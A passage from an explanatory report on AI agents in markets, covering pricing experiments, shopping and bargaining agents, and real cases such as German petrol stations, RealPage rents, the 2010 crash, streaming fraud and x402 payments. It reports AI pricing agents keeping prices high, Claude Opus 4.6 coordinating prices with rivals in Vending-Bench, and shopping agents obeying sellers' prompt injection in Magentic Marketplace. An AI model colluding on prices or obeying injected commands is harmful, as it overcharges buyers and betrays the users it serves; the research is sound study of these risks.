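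The agents' written plans suggest a reason. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. It set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that concern about price wars raised prices, though it was probably only one of several causes, because fewer than three sentences in a thousand mentioned price wars. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the main findings also hold for GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting.

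Two copies of one model can end up with high or low prices, depending on how a firm sets them up. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) uses a harsher market, in which the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. In such a market, older learning programs mostly compete prices down almost to cost. With one unusual algorithm excluded, 20 of the 21 pairings had reached the competitive range after ten million periods.

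Language models kept prices high when they were given the full price history, including the rival's prices, and set a new price every period. But when they were given only a summary of their own results and chose a spread of prices for the next 25 periods, prices fell almost to the lowest level available.

Bichler and colleagues then changed one feature at a time, in a market with slightly different products, and ran each variant five times. Asking for a spread of prices instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full history with a summary, lowered prices the most. Agents with full histories and visible rival prices discussed the opponent in 96 to 99% of their notes, compared with 3 to 6% for agents that had only summaries and could not see the rival's prices. This fits the punishment explanation, because a seller that cannot see a rival's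 price has trouble recognising a cut. Single runs varied widely, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

In one run, the rival followed a fixed rule, raising its price by one step after making a sale and lowering it by one step after making none. If the two prices were equal, the sellers split the customers, and that counted as a sale. From the third period on, the language model charged the same price as the rival, so the rival kept selling and kept raising its price. Both reached the highest allowed price in period 21 and stayed there.

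The strategy failed against other opponents. One learning program that could see the model's prices slightly undercut them and took 71% of the profits over 300 periods. After about 200 periods the model abandoned the strategy, and both prices fell. Firms might also adopt language models for reasons that are good for customers. The kind of model that saw only summaries earned 71 to 72% of the market's profit against four older programs, mostly by finding lower prices faster.

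### When sellers differ

Patience matters for the same reason as in the example above. Suppose B answered any cut by charging the competitive price forever. A would then earn 41.0 once and 22.3 in every later period, instead of 33.7 throughout. Keeping the high price is better for A when

33.7 ≥ (1 − δ) × 41.0 + δ × 22.3

which requires δ to be at least 0.39. A firm that counts next period's profit at less than 39% of this period's will cut.

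Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used a similar argument to predict that high prices would be harder to sustain when sellers differ. They tested this with DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model, and varied the agents' patience by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
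| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient agent, one concerned only with current profit | 10% |
| One agent with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program still learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller version of the model | 21% |

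Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile. Five sellers competed away nearly all of the excess, and a Q-learning program could not follow the cooperative signals in a language model's prices. But in two cases the price was at least as high as with a matched pair. Three sellers took longer than two to settle and then charged more. When the models differed in size, the larger one led and the smaller one followed, so a gap in ability did not protect buyers.

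Fish and colleagues also tried firms with different pricing agents and still found prices above the competitive level. The two results are compatible, because increases of 7 or 10% are smaller than 22% but still cost buyers money. Together they suggest that buyers are most at risk in markets where there are few sellers, who use similar software and can see one another's prices. Sellers can see one another's prices in many online markets. The next section considers whether real prices have risen for this reason.

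The agents in these experiments could communicate only through prices. In *Vending-Bench*, a test by the company Andon Labs, AI agents run competing vending businesses and can talk to each other. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals there and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked." Human managers who did this would be breaking the law in most countries. This single reported case shows that such behaviour can occur, but not how common it is.

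An owner who chooses an agent by its profits also learns little about how it earns them. In *E-Commerce Bench*, 18 leading models each ran a simulated online shop for a year. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, turning 100,000 into more than 1.4 million, but ranked 16th on fraud avoidance.

### Agents that shop

People shopping online tend to choose from the top of the page. The newest evidence suggests that AI agents consider the whole list more evenly than people do. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), a study from October, people and language models chose from randomly ordered lists. Most models had a low position bias, lower than that of people.

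Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five language models with field data on human shoppers. The models searched more widely than people, and a low rank deterred them less. Unlike the human shoppers, they were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. Reasoning for longer before choosing reduced this bias in every model that had it. Longer reasoning uses more computing, so a user on a cheaper setting may get a more biased shopper without knowing it.

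Labels and ratings influence the agents too. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues built a mock shopping site that showed eight products at a time. They shuffled the positions, varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added labels at random to measure how much each change affected the agents' choices. The table gives the new probability of purchase for a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

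| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall pick" label from the platform | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The models preferred cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products, and were about as sensitive to price as people are. But they gave so much weight to the platform's "overall pick" label that a seller with it could charge between 65% and 138% more, depending on the model, without losing customers. A platform could therefore use such labels to steer a large share of the agents' spending, including towards the products that make it the most money.

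A product's position also affected the agents' choices, and the effect differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was near the middle of the top row. An instruction to ignore position barely reduced the effect. Telling the agent to prioritize price made it more sensitive to price and less influenced by the platform's label, so users can correct some of an agent's biases if they know about them.

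The agents often bought a few favourite products and ignored the rest, and a model update could reshuffle market shares. Households using the same model would share its favourites and all switch when it was updated. In the theory of delegated buying, shared leanings of this kind can distort prices. Besbes and colleagues later extended the work to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. They again found that platform endorsement helps a product, a sponsored label hurts it and position effects vary between models. On simple tasks with one clearly best product, newer agents did better than older ones.

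### Sellers who cater to the agents

Sellers will learn what AI buying agents tend to choose. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* reports an experiment in which an AI model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. The experiment compared 200 choices before the change with 200 after it. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. The rewriting had no clear effect in three quarters of the cases, but in the others the effect could be large, such as 23.6 points for an iPhone cover. A better description may help buyers, but these agents responded to new wording for an unchanged product.

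Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* is a simulated market in which agents for 100 customers search among agents for 300 businesses, ask questions, receive offers and pay. A customer might want a restaurant with particular dishes and free parking. The researchers scored each purchase by what the wanted items were worth to the customer minus the price. They also tested dishonest sellers. Some businesses made false claims, such as invented awards and reviews, or warned of food poisoning at competing restaurants. Others used prompt injection, hiding commands in messages in the hope that the agent would obey them.

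None of the tactics affected Claude Sonnet 4's choices. GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to the dishonest businesses when those businesses used prompt injection. The two small models also paid more to businesses that simply boasted. Resistance to these tactics therefore depends on the model, and most shoppers would have no way to check it.

A more general weakness was accepting the first offer. GPT-4o always took the first proposal, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 93.3% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.7% of the time. These rates equal 15, 14 and 13 out of 15, so each may rest on as few as 15 choices. Even so, a consistent preference for the first offer would reward businesses for answering quickly instead of for being cheap or good. The scoring gave no credit for saved time, so although a person in a hurry might reasonably take the first acceptable offer, doing so in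 this market could only cost the customer money.

When the search returned up to 100 results instead of 3, customers' average gain fell for every model, from about 1,800 to 600 with Claude Sonnet 4 and from about 1,850 to 1,700 with GPT-4.1. Most of the models contacted only a handful of sellers, however many they found. The argument that agents will sharpen competition depends on their comparing far more sellers than people can.

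### Agents that bargain

In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, let AI agents trade its employees' belongings. In the experiment, described in *Project Deal* (2026), 69 volunteers in the San Francisco office each had a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices and in what style. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel without consulting the volunteers. In the version of the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the volunteers met to hand over the goods.

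The researchers ran three other versions of the market with the same people and goods. In two of the four versions, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each volunteer had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The volunteers did not know about this difference until they had filled in a survey.

People represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, did worse than those with Opus, who completed about two more deals on average. An Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent would, and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same person's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the selling agent and $38 when Haiku was.

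The volunteers mostly did not notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one of the mixed markets and Opus in the other, then ranked the results without knowing which was which. Seventeen preferred the Opus result and eleven the Haiku result. If they had all chosen at random, a split at least that favourable to Opus would have occurred about one time in six.

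Instructions about negotiating style mattered less than which model the agent used. Some volunteers told their agents to bargain hard, but after the researchers adjusted for the higher asking prices those volunteers had set, their agents got no better prices than others, whether buying or selling. The agents did follow instructions, and one played a cowboy down on his luck at a volunteer's request. They also made choices few people would make, such as buying a man the same snowboard he already owned.

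This is the most direct evidence so far on whether people could correct an automated market through their own choices. A shopper who tastes worse coffee can change cafés, but a person whose agent got $38 for a bike never sees the $65 that another agent would have got, so she has no reason to switch. Published comparisons of agents might fill that gap in real markets, as they do for other products that buyers cannot judge alone. The volunteers were also colleagues trading ping-pong balls and spare bikes in good humour, with less reason to check their results than someone selling a house.

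Economists expect people to choose their bargaining agents strategically once they can. Hadfield and Koh recall the old insight that it helps to send a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than you are. This has practical limits with human negotiators, but people can set an AI agent's preferences quite freely. If both sides sent agents that hardly cared about reaching a deal, many worthwhile deals would fail and everyone would be worse off. Project Deal did not test this, because one company's models represented everybody.

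### Human and AI game designers

People might keep some influence over an automated economy as workers if buyers wanted human work for its own sake. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this in a market with 1,025 participants in the United States and more than 1,600 computer games. One group of 296 people designed games and then bought one another's. Another 180 participants, who were game developers, graphic designers and other creative professionals, only designed games, and the other 549 only bought them.

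Designers began with a plain game, such as falling blocks, and improved it in three rounds of messages to a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. For the AI-only games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one short description of a better game, and the same coding agent built it without testing or revision. Buyers tried each game and stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain original. A computer then drew a random price, and they bought at that price if it was below their limit. Their limit affected whether they bought but not the price, so they had no reason to misstate it.

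The first group of buyers were willing to pay an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for games that people had designed. Professional designers did better than amateurs but worse than the AI. Buyers also rated the AI's games as more creative. Before they saw the AI's idea, amateurs had predicted that their own game would fetch 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals had predicted 17 cents more.

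Conlon and Schwardmann then tested whether knowing who had designed each game changed what buyers would pay. Buyers who did not know would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games, and those who knew would pay 6.0 cents more, a difference well within chance. Buyers who were told recalled the designer correctly for 92.8% of games, so most had registered the information. Without labels, buyers could not tell the AI's games from those designed by humans. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference.

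The reported figures imply a margin of error of roughly 6 cents either way on the effect of telling buyers whether a human or an AI made the game, so the experiment cannot rule out a modest preference for human work. But any such preference was too weak to offset the AI's advantage. The test was also narrow, because a minute with a computer game gives a buyer no relationship with its maker, unlike a concert or a visit from a nurse. Conlon and Schwardmann are unsure whether the result extends to star musicians and authors.

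The market in this experiment responded to people, who held the money and whose tastes decided which games earned the most. But the need for human designers disappeared. Four fifths of the designers said they were at least moderately proud of what they had made.

### What laboratory markets leave out

These experiments involved little money. Buyers in the game risked less than a dollar at a time, and nobody lost anything when a simulated restaurant cheated an agent. People may watch an agent more closely when it spends their rent money, but firms would also invest far more in exploiting it.

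The pricing experiments also covered a short time, less than ten months if each of the 300 periods were a day. The number of sellers stayed fixed, whereas in a real market high prices attract new ones. Keppo and colleagues' results for four and five sellers suggest that entry could bring prices down a long way. The buyers were a formula, so they could not complain, organise a boycott or do without the product out of anger.

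Companies have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, and some findings have held up better than others in newer models. High prices appeared with GPT-4 in the original experiments and again with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The evidence on shopping is less settled, with strong position effects in the 2025 models and weaker ones in some later tests. An update may remove a weakness such as obeying hidden commands, but it may also introduce new ones.

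These markets had no laws, so no seller could be fined for fixing prices and no customer could demand a refund. In a real firm, fear of a fine might lead managers to tell their software not to collude. There is some evidence that this works, since Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction. But a regulator who read only a firm's instructions could miss the problem. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, two harmless-looking instructions led to very different prices, and Bichler and colleagues found that the information a model receives can matter as much as its instructions.

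## What automated markets already in use have done

In the laboratory, pricing programs learned to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. Software has also set prices and placed trades in real markets for many years. Researchers cannot rerun a real market without the software, so they estimate its effect from comparisons, which are less precise than laboratory experiments. But real markets have customers, courts and owners who can run out of money, so researchers can learn from their history how long a fault lasted, who noticed it and what ended it.

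### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public office, the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, so economists can track each station's prices. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used the reports to measure how the software affected margins, the gap between the pump price and the station's wholesale cost.

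No public record lists the stations that bought the software, so Assad and colleagues looked for dates when a station's pricing changed abruptly, such as when it began changing prices more often or responding to rivals faster. Most of those dates fell around the time the software came on the market. Stations that buy the software may also differ from those that don't, since a manager who fears a price war has more reason to want it. To address this, the economists used decisions made at brand headquarters. When a brand adopts the software centrally, its station in a given town becomes more likely to use it, for reasons unrelated to competition in that town.

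Margins rose only where stations had competitors. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, stations with no rival nearby should have gained too. In Assad's 2020 working paper, the rise was 9% in markets with competition. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. These percentages come from an early version of the study, so the pattern is more reliable than the size of the increases. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, as one would expect if the programs needed time to learn.

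The petrol evidence is the closest real-world counterpart to the pricing experiments, which also found the highest prices where a few sellers used similar software and could see one another's prices. But it is indirect, and Assad and colleagues knew of no direct evidence that any petrol brand or software firm had behaved anticompetitively.

Motorists paid the higher prices, and few are likely to have noticed. If a station earns 8 cents on a litre, a 28% rise in that margin adds a little over 2 cents, or about €1.10 on a 50-litre tank, which ordinary changes in oil prices can easily hide. Economists found the effect because a public office had been collecting the data for another purpose, and they report nothing that ended it.

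### Rents in the United States

RealPage, a company in Texas, sells software that recommends a rent for each vacant flat. Its recommendations drew on private information about leases that competing landlords had supplied. Landlords had used such software since the 2000s, but it attracted little public attention until October 2022, when the news organisation ProPublica described how it worked. In one Seattle neighbourhood, ten property managers ran 70% of the flats, and all ten used RealPage's pricing software. Tenants then sued, and in August 2024 the US Justice Department did too. (The section on regulation covers what came of the lawsuits.)

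*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, by the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, examines the software's effect on rents between 2005 and 2019. Landlords who used it raised rents more than others in good times and cut them more in bad times, which suggests that it helped them respond to the market. But rents were also higher where more landlords used it, and the pattern was more consistent with landlords maximising their joint profit than with each maximising its own. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated the extra cost at about $25 a month per flat. In December 2024 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated it at $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total for 2023.

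Both figures depend on a model of what rents would have been without coordination, and the gap between them suggests how uncertain such models are. Tenants know even less, since they can see that their rent has gone up but not that the landlord across the road took advice from the same program.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructs the events.

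At 2.32 pm a fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

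The selling program counted this as volume. When 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, its rule required it to sell 900 in the next. At 40,000, it had to sell 3,600, even if no new buyers had arrived. Each program was following its owner's instructions.

At 2.45 pm a safeguard at the futures exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes because trading firms had switched off their software or stopped offering sensible prices. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier, but they did not cancel sales at half price.

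The markets opened as usual on 7 May 2010, although nobody could yet say what had gone wrong the day before. The regulators published their explanation almost five months later, but it did not settle the matter. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house near London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year, but economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

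Regulators introduced trading halts for single shares within weeks, and in 2013 began to replace them with the present system. For a large company's share, the exchanges reject any trade more than about 5% away from its average price over the last five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. A separate halt for the whole market dates from the crash of 1987. It now stops trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and did so on four days in March 2020, early in the pandemic.

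People set these limits, but software applies them because a committee could not act within five seconds. The brakes have also caused problems. On 24 August 2015 they halted trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to price a fund when some of its shares had stopped trading. China introduced a market-wide brake on 4 January 2016 and withdrew it the same week, after it had closed the market early on two days. Fear of a halt had probably led investors to sell sooner.

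### Machine-made songs with machine listeners

Software in the petrol, rental and share markets served people who wanted petrol, homes or returns. Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina, built something closer to a closed loop, in which software made songs and other software played them.

A streaming service typically pays a share of its revenue into a pool and divides the pool by the number of plays. Suppose the pool is $1 million and people play 190 million songs. Each play earns about 0.53 cents. If bots add another 10 million plays, each play earns 0.5 cents, and $50,000 goes to the owner of the bots. A singer with 100,000 genuine plays loses about $26.

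*United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, reproduces Smith's calculations from October 2017. He had 1,040 bot accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day at roughly half a cent per play, which came to $3,307 a day, or $1.2 million a year. Each account therefore brought in about $95 a month, while a family plan covering several accounts cost around $15. Smith reinvested $1.3 million of the royalties in the accounts, as an owner in von Neumann's growth model would, but the rest of the money came from people's subscriptions.

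Smith needed many songs because a billion plays of one song would attract attention. From 2018 the head of an AI music company supplied him with thousands of songs a week, and he spread the plays thinly across them. He gave the songs and performers randomly generated names, such as the song "Zygotic Washstands" and the artist Calm Knuckles. According to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026), his songs had 81 million plays on YouTube Music family plans in April 2023, compared with 9.3 million for Taylor Swift's whole catalogue.

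A distributor warned Smith in March 2018 that one of his songs looked suspicious, and in October it told him it would remove his music. In 2019 a streaming platform accused him of fraud and, according to his own complaint, withheld money. He denied everything, demanded proof and carried on. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, a non-profit that collects only one kind of songwriters' royalty, halted its payments to him in the spring of 2023, five years after the first warning. Prosecutors charged him in 2024, alleging in the indictment that the scheme had continued until that year. On 6 October 2026 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to give up almost $8.1 million.

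Smith's lawyers asked for probation, arguing that no single artist had lost much, according to Pulse Nigeria's *Man makes $8m using bots to stream his AI-generated music*. Prosecutors answered that every fake play had diluted every real one. Both were right, and together these points explain why the scheme lasted, because it took money from every musician but no musician would hire a lawyer over $26.

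Spotify said that less than 1% of the $10 million in the indictment came from its platform, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify*. Spotify has an interest in saying so, but the figure suggests that better checks would have caught Smith earlier.

The French streaming service Deezer has published the most detail on how common such fraud is. In January 2026 it was receiving 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about 39% of new music. By November it was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of new music, according to The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*. AI music accounts for only 1 to 3% of plays, and up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*.

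On these figures, fraudulent plays of AI music make up at most about 2.6% of everything played on Deezer. That is no more than a third of all the fraud there, so most of it still uses music that people made. The 85% is also partly a result of Deezer keeping AI tracks out of its recommendations, which means fewer people come across them and bots account for a larger share of their plays. Deezer does not pay for plays it identifies as fraudulent, and it deletes AI tracks that have been used for fraud or that nobody has played for six months, according to Phonandroid's *Deezer récompensé pour sa lutte contre l'IA*. Deezer also supplies its detection technology to royalty societies, so it benefits if the problem seems large.

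### Payments between AI agents

Tech Times reported that by late April 2026 about 69,000 AI agents had made more than 165 million payments, worth roughly $50 million in total, through a system called x402. When a program requests something from a website, such as a page of data, the website replies with a price. The program then signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of one dollar, without needing a person to approve each purchase. A company called a facilitator records the payment on a blockchain, a public ledger, and pays the fee for recording it.

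The total has grown since then, mostly in the number of payments. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain research firm TRM Labs, counted 198.9 million payments worth $52.7 million by September. Both totals include much activity that is not real trade. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* removed test payments and wash trades, in which people pay themselves to simulate activity, and found $15.0 million in 109.6 million payments as of 21 April. Levine, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, gave three totals for one 30-day period: $24 million in a press report, about $3 million on the blockchain and $1.6 million without wash trades. Levine works for a fund that invests in this field, so he had little reason to understate the figure.

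Faking a payment is easy because the facilitator covers the fee. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, studied the 136.7 million payments recorded on Base, the main x402 blockchain, in the 280 days to 23 June 2026. They estimate that anyone could reproduce all of them for about $356,000 in fees, or a quarter of a cent each, which the facilitators would pay. The usual signs of fake payments did not help, because genuine agents also pay tiny, identical sums at all hours, so Ling and colleagues checked only whether the money ever reached somebody else.

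| What the ledger shows | Share of payments | Share of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Payer and seller are one wallet, or the money never leaves a closed group of wallets | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Payer and seller belong to one linked group of wallets | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| The seller is outside any group that the researchers could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets made nearly all the payments in which payer and seller were the same. They paid themselves 27 million times in a November 2025 campaign, and all stopped within two seconds of each other. Another operator put $10,000 into 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to a single account in the same group. About 98% of the $415,765 that account received went back to the wallet that had supplied the money, and the same dollars were reused. Software was paying software, but with starting capital that somebody had supplied.

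The amount of real trade is uncertain because the ledger does not record who controls a wallet. Linked wallets could belong to a legitimate company that manages its customers' agents. Ling and colleagues therefore give a range for real trade, from the $187,861 that went to services they could name to the $20.3 million that they could not prove was fake.

Hodge estimated how much of the trade came from AI agents instead of ordinary scripts. After he removed self-payments, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, $25.6 million remained. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that looked like agent activity, depending on how strict the test was, and the agents moved about $5,000 to $11,000 a month. The true share may be higher, because he looked for payers whose amounts vary and so missed any agent that always buys the same thing from the same seller.

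The quality of the trade may be improving, but the dollar amounts have shrunk. Early in 2026 the crypto research firm Four Pillars cited data that put the artificial share of activity at somewhere above 20%, down from about 90%. That is far below the share Ling and colleagues found over a longer period with a stricter definition. Cryptopolitan, a newsletter on cryptocurrency, put the record week at just over $10 million, in November 2025, the same month as the self-payment campaign. Its figures for 17 August 2026 add up to about $368,000.

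Most of what remains is intermediate demand. Levine's examples are web scraping at one cent a query, image generation, and a service that finds contact details for sales teams. The sales teams' agents pay on their own, but the teams want the leads so they can sell to customers.

No regulator stepped in. People outside the system noticed the problem because the ledger is public and researchers could trace the money. Anyone who read the count of payments as a count of customers was misled, possibly including investors.

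### Businesses run by AI agents

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind the vending test in the previous section, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over chat, while people filled the shelves. The shop lost money. Claude ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had invented. Anthropic wrote that it would not have hired Claude for the job.

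In a second phase, which Anthropic reported that December, newer models with stricter procedures for checking costs and prices mostly stopped losing money. The same month, The Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in its newsroom. Reporters persuaded it to give away its stock, partly with a forged document from a board of directors, and it lost more than $1,000. In all these trials the customers knew they were dealing with an AI and enjoyed testing it, which made running the shop harder than it would be in ordinary trade. The sums were also small enough for the owners to accept the losses as part of an experiment.

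RentAHuman, a site that opened in February 2026, let AI agents hire people for errands and pay them in stablecoins. Tech Times describes an analysis of the site's first weeks that found about 83 visible active profiles. A $40 job to collect a parcel drew 30 applicants but went unfilled for days.

An agent that earned enough to cover its own costs would matter more to the claim that an economy can run without people, because no owner could shut the agent down by refusing to pay its bills. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes a design in which agents would sell services for cryptocurrency and spend the proceeds on computing and electricity. Xu writes that every action an agent takes today ultimately depends on a person who holds the bank account, the legal identity or the keys to the wallet.

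The x402 records give a rough indication of whether agents could cover their costs. Of the 811 recipients in the system's main catalogue, 624 had ever received a payment, and half of those had earned less than $4 in total. Only 97 had earned $100 or more. Many of these recipients are ordinary companies, so the number of agents that could pay for even a cheap server out of their own earnings must be even smaller, and might be zero.

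### AI companies that buy from one another

The AI industry's finances may contain a much larger loop. In September 2025 the chip maker Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would fill its data centres with Nvidia's chips. Amazon, which sells computing to OpenAI, invested $50 billion in the company in February 2026, according to Tech Times.

Suppose a chip maker invests 10 in an AI company, which spends all 10 on chips that cost 3 to make. The chip maker reports sales of 10 and a profit of 7. Its cash has fallen by 3, and it owns a share of the AI company. If that company later finds enough paying customers, the share will be valuable. If not, the chip maker has given away chips that cost it 3, and the reported profit was not real. The arrangement can continue as long as somebody is willing to supply the 3, so it can postpone the need for a final customer but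 not remove it.

Estimates of how much AI investment adds to American growth vary widely. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. That category covers much more than AI, and it includes imported equipment, which is subtracted elsewhere in the GDP statistics because it was made abroad. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, using a narrower definition, attributed roughly two fifths of growth in the first nine months of 2025 to AI investment. Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs, who gave more weight to imports, thought AI investment had added "basically zero" that year. Of the three, the St. Louis figure is probably the most useful for judging how much spending depends on the AI boom, and Hatzius's for judging how much US production depends on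 it.

Nobody outside the companies can say exactly how much of the money they spend comes from paying customers. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he expected annualized revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of the year, and put the company's data centre commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year. That revenue would cover about a ninth of the yearly commitment. OpenAI's revenue and plans have both changed since, and the gap alone doesn't show that the economy is closed, because railways also spent heavily before they had passengers.

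### Buying, understanding and approval

None of these cases supports the claim that an economy can run without human buyers. The two closest cases relied on outside money. Subscribers paid for Smith's bots, and operators and facilitators paid for the circular x402 payments. Neither produced anything it could use to expand, whereas von Neumann's economy uses machines and energy to make more machines and energy. An AI company that kept buying chips for years after its investors had given up on finding customers would be much stronger evidence.

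The claim about understanding has much better support. After the 2010 crash, trading went on for months without an agreed explanation and for years without a complete one. Motorists and tenants could not trace the prices they paid to a program. But in each case somebody was able to work out much of what had happened because records existed: the German price reports, the exchanges' order data, a public ledger. An automated market that kept no such records, or kept them private, would be much harder to correct.

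The evidence on whether automated markets need people's approval is mixed. Tenants and musicians clearly did not agree to what was happening, yet it continued for years. These cases show slow correction, however. Evidence that an automated economy can run without human consent would have to include cases in which people tried to stop an automated market and could not, and none of these comes close. Once someone with the power to act knew about a problem, the remedy was usually an ordinary one, such as a royalty collective stopping payment, a court passing sentence or an exchange applying a rule.

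How quickly that happened depended mostly on how the harm was spread. A crash that took 5% off the market in minutes triggered a trading pause within seconds of its worst moment, while a few extra cents on a tank of petrol or $26 lost from a singer's royalties could go unnoticed for years. The record includes only the cases that somebody eventually caught, so it would miss software that overcharges many people by very little in a market where nobody publishes prices.

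## Consumer choice: surveys and buying behaviour

The motorists and tenants who overpaid could do little about it as customers, because nothing at the pump or in the lease showed that software had raised the price. Yet economists mostly rely on buyers to discipline firms, since a firm that nobody buys from must eventually change or close. That works only if buyers notice a bad deal and act on it, and the evidence on how often they do is mixed even where no AI is involved.

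### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman named the two things an unhappy customer can do. Exit means buying elsewhere, and voice means trying to get the seller to improve, for instance by complaining to the manager or joining a campaign. The woman who crossed the street for better coffee used exit. If she had told the first café that its beans had got worse, she would have used voice, and the owner would have known why his sales were falling.

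Hirschman argued that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries because the lorries had taken away the customers who cared most about quality, who would also have complained the loudest. The railway could afford to lose them because the state covered its losses. Customers' ability to leave can also fail to make private firms improve. If two phone companies are equally bad, the angry customers of each move to the other, and neither loses business overall. Sellers whose pricing programs have all settled on the same high price are in a similar position, because customers who leave find the same price elsewhere.

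Complaints matter most where customers can't easily switch companies. The economists Joshua Gans, Avi Goldfarb and Mara Lederman studied tweets to US airlines. Complaints rose when flights ran late, especially in cities where one airline operated a large share of the flights, and airlines were more likely to answer customers from those cities. AI has made complaining easier. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that by late 2024, about 18% of the text in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was written with the help of language models. Firms can automate their replies too, so a rise in complaints doesn't necessarily mean that each one gets more attention.

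### Subscriptions that people forget

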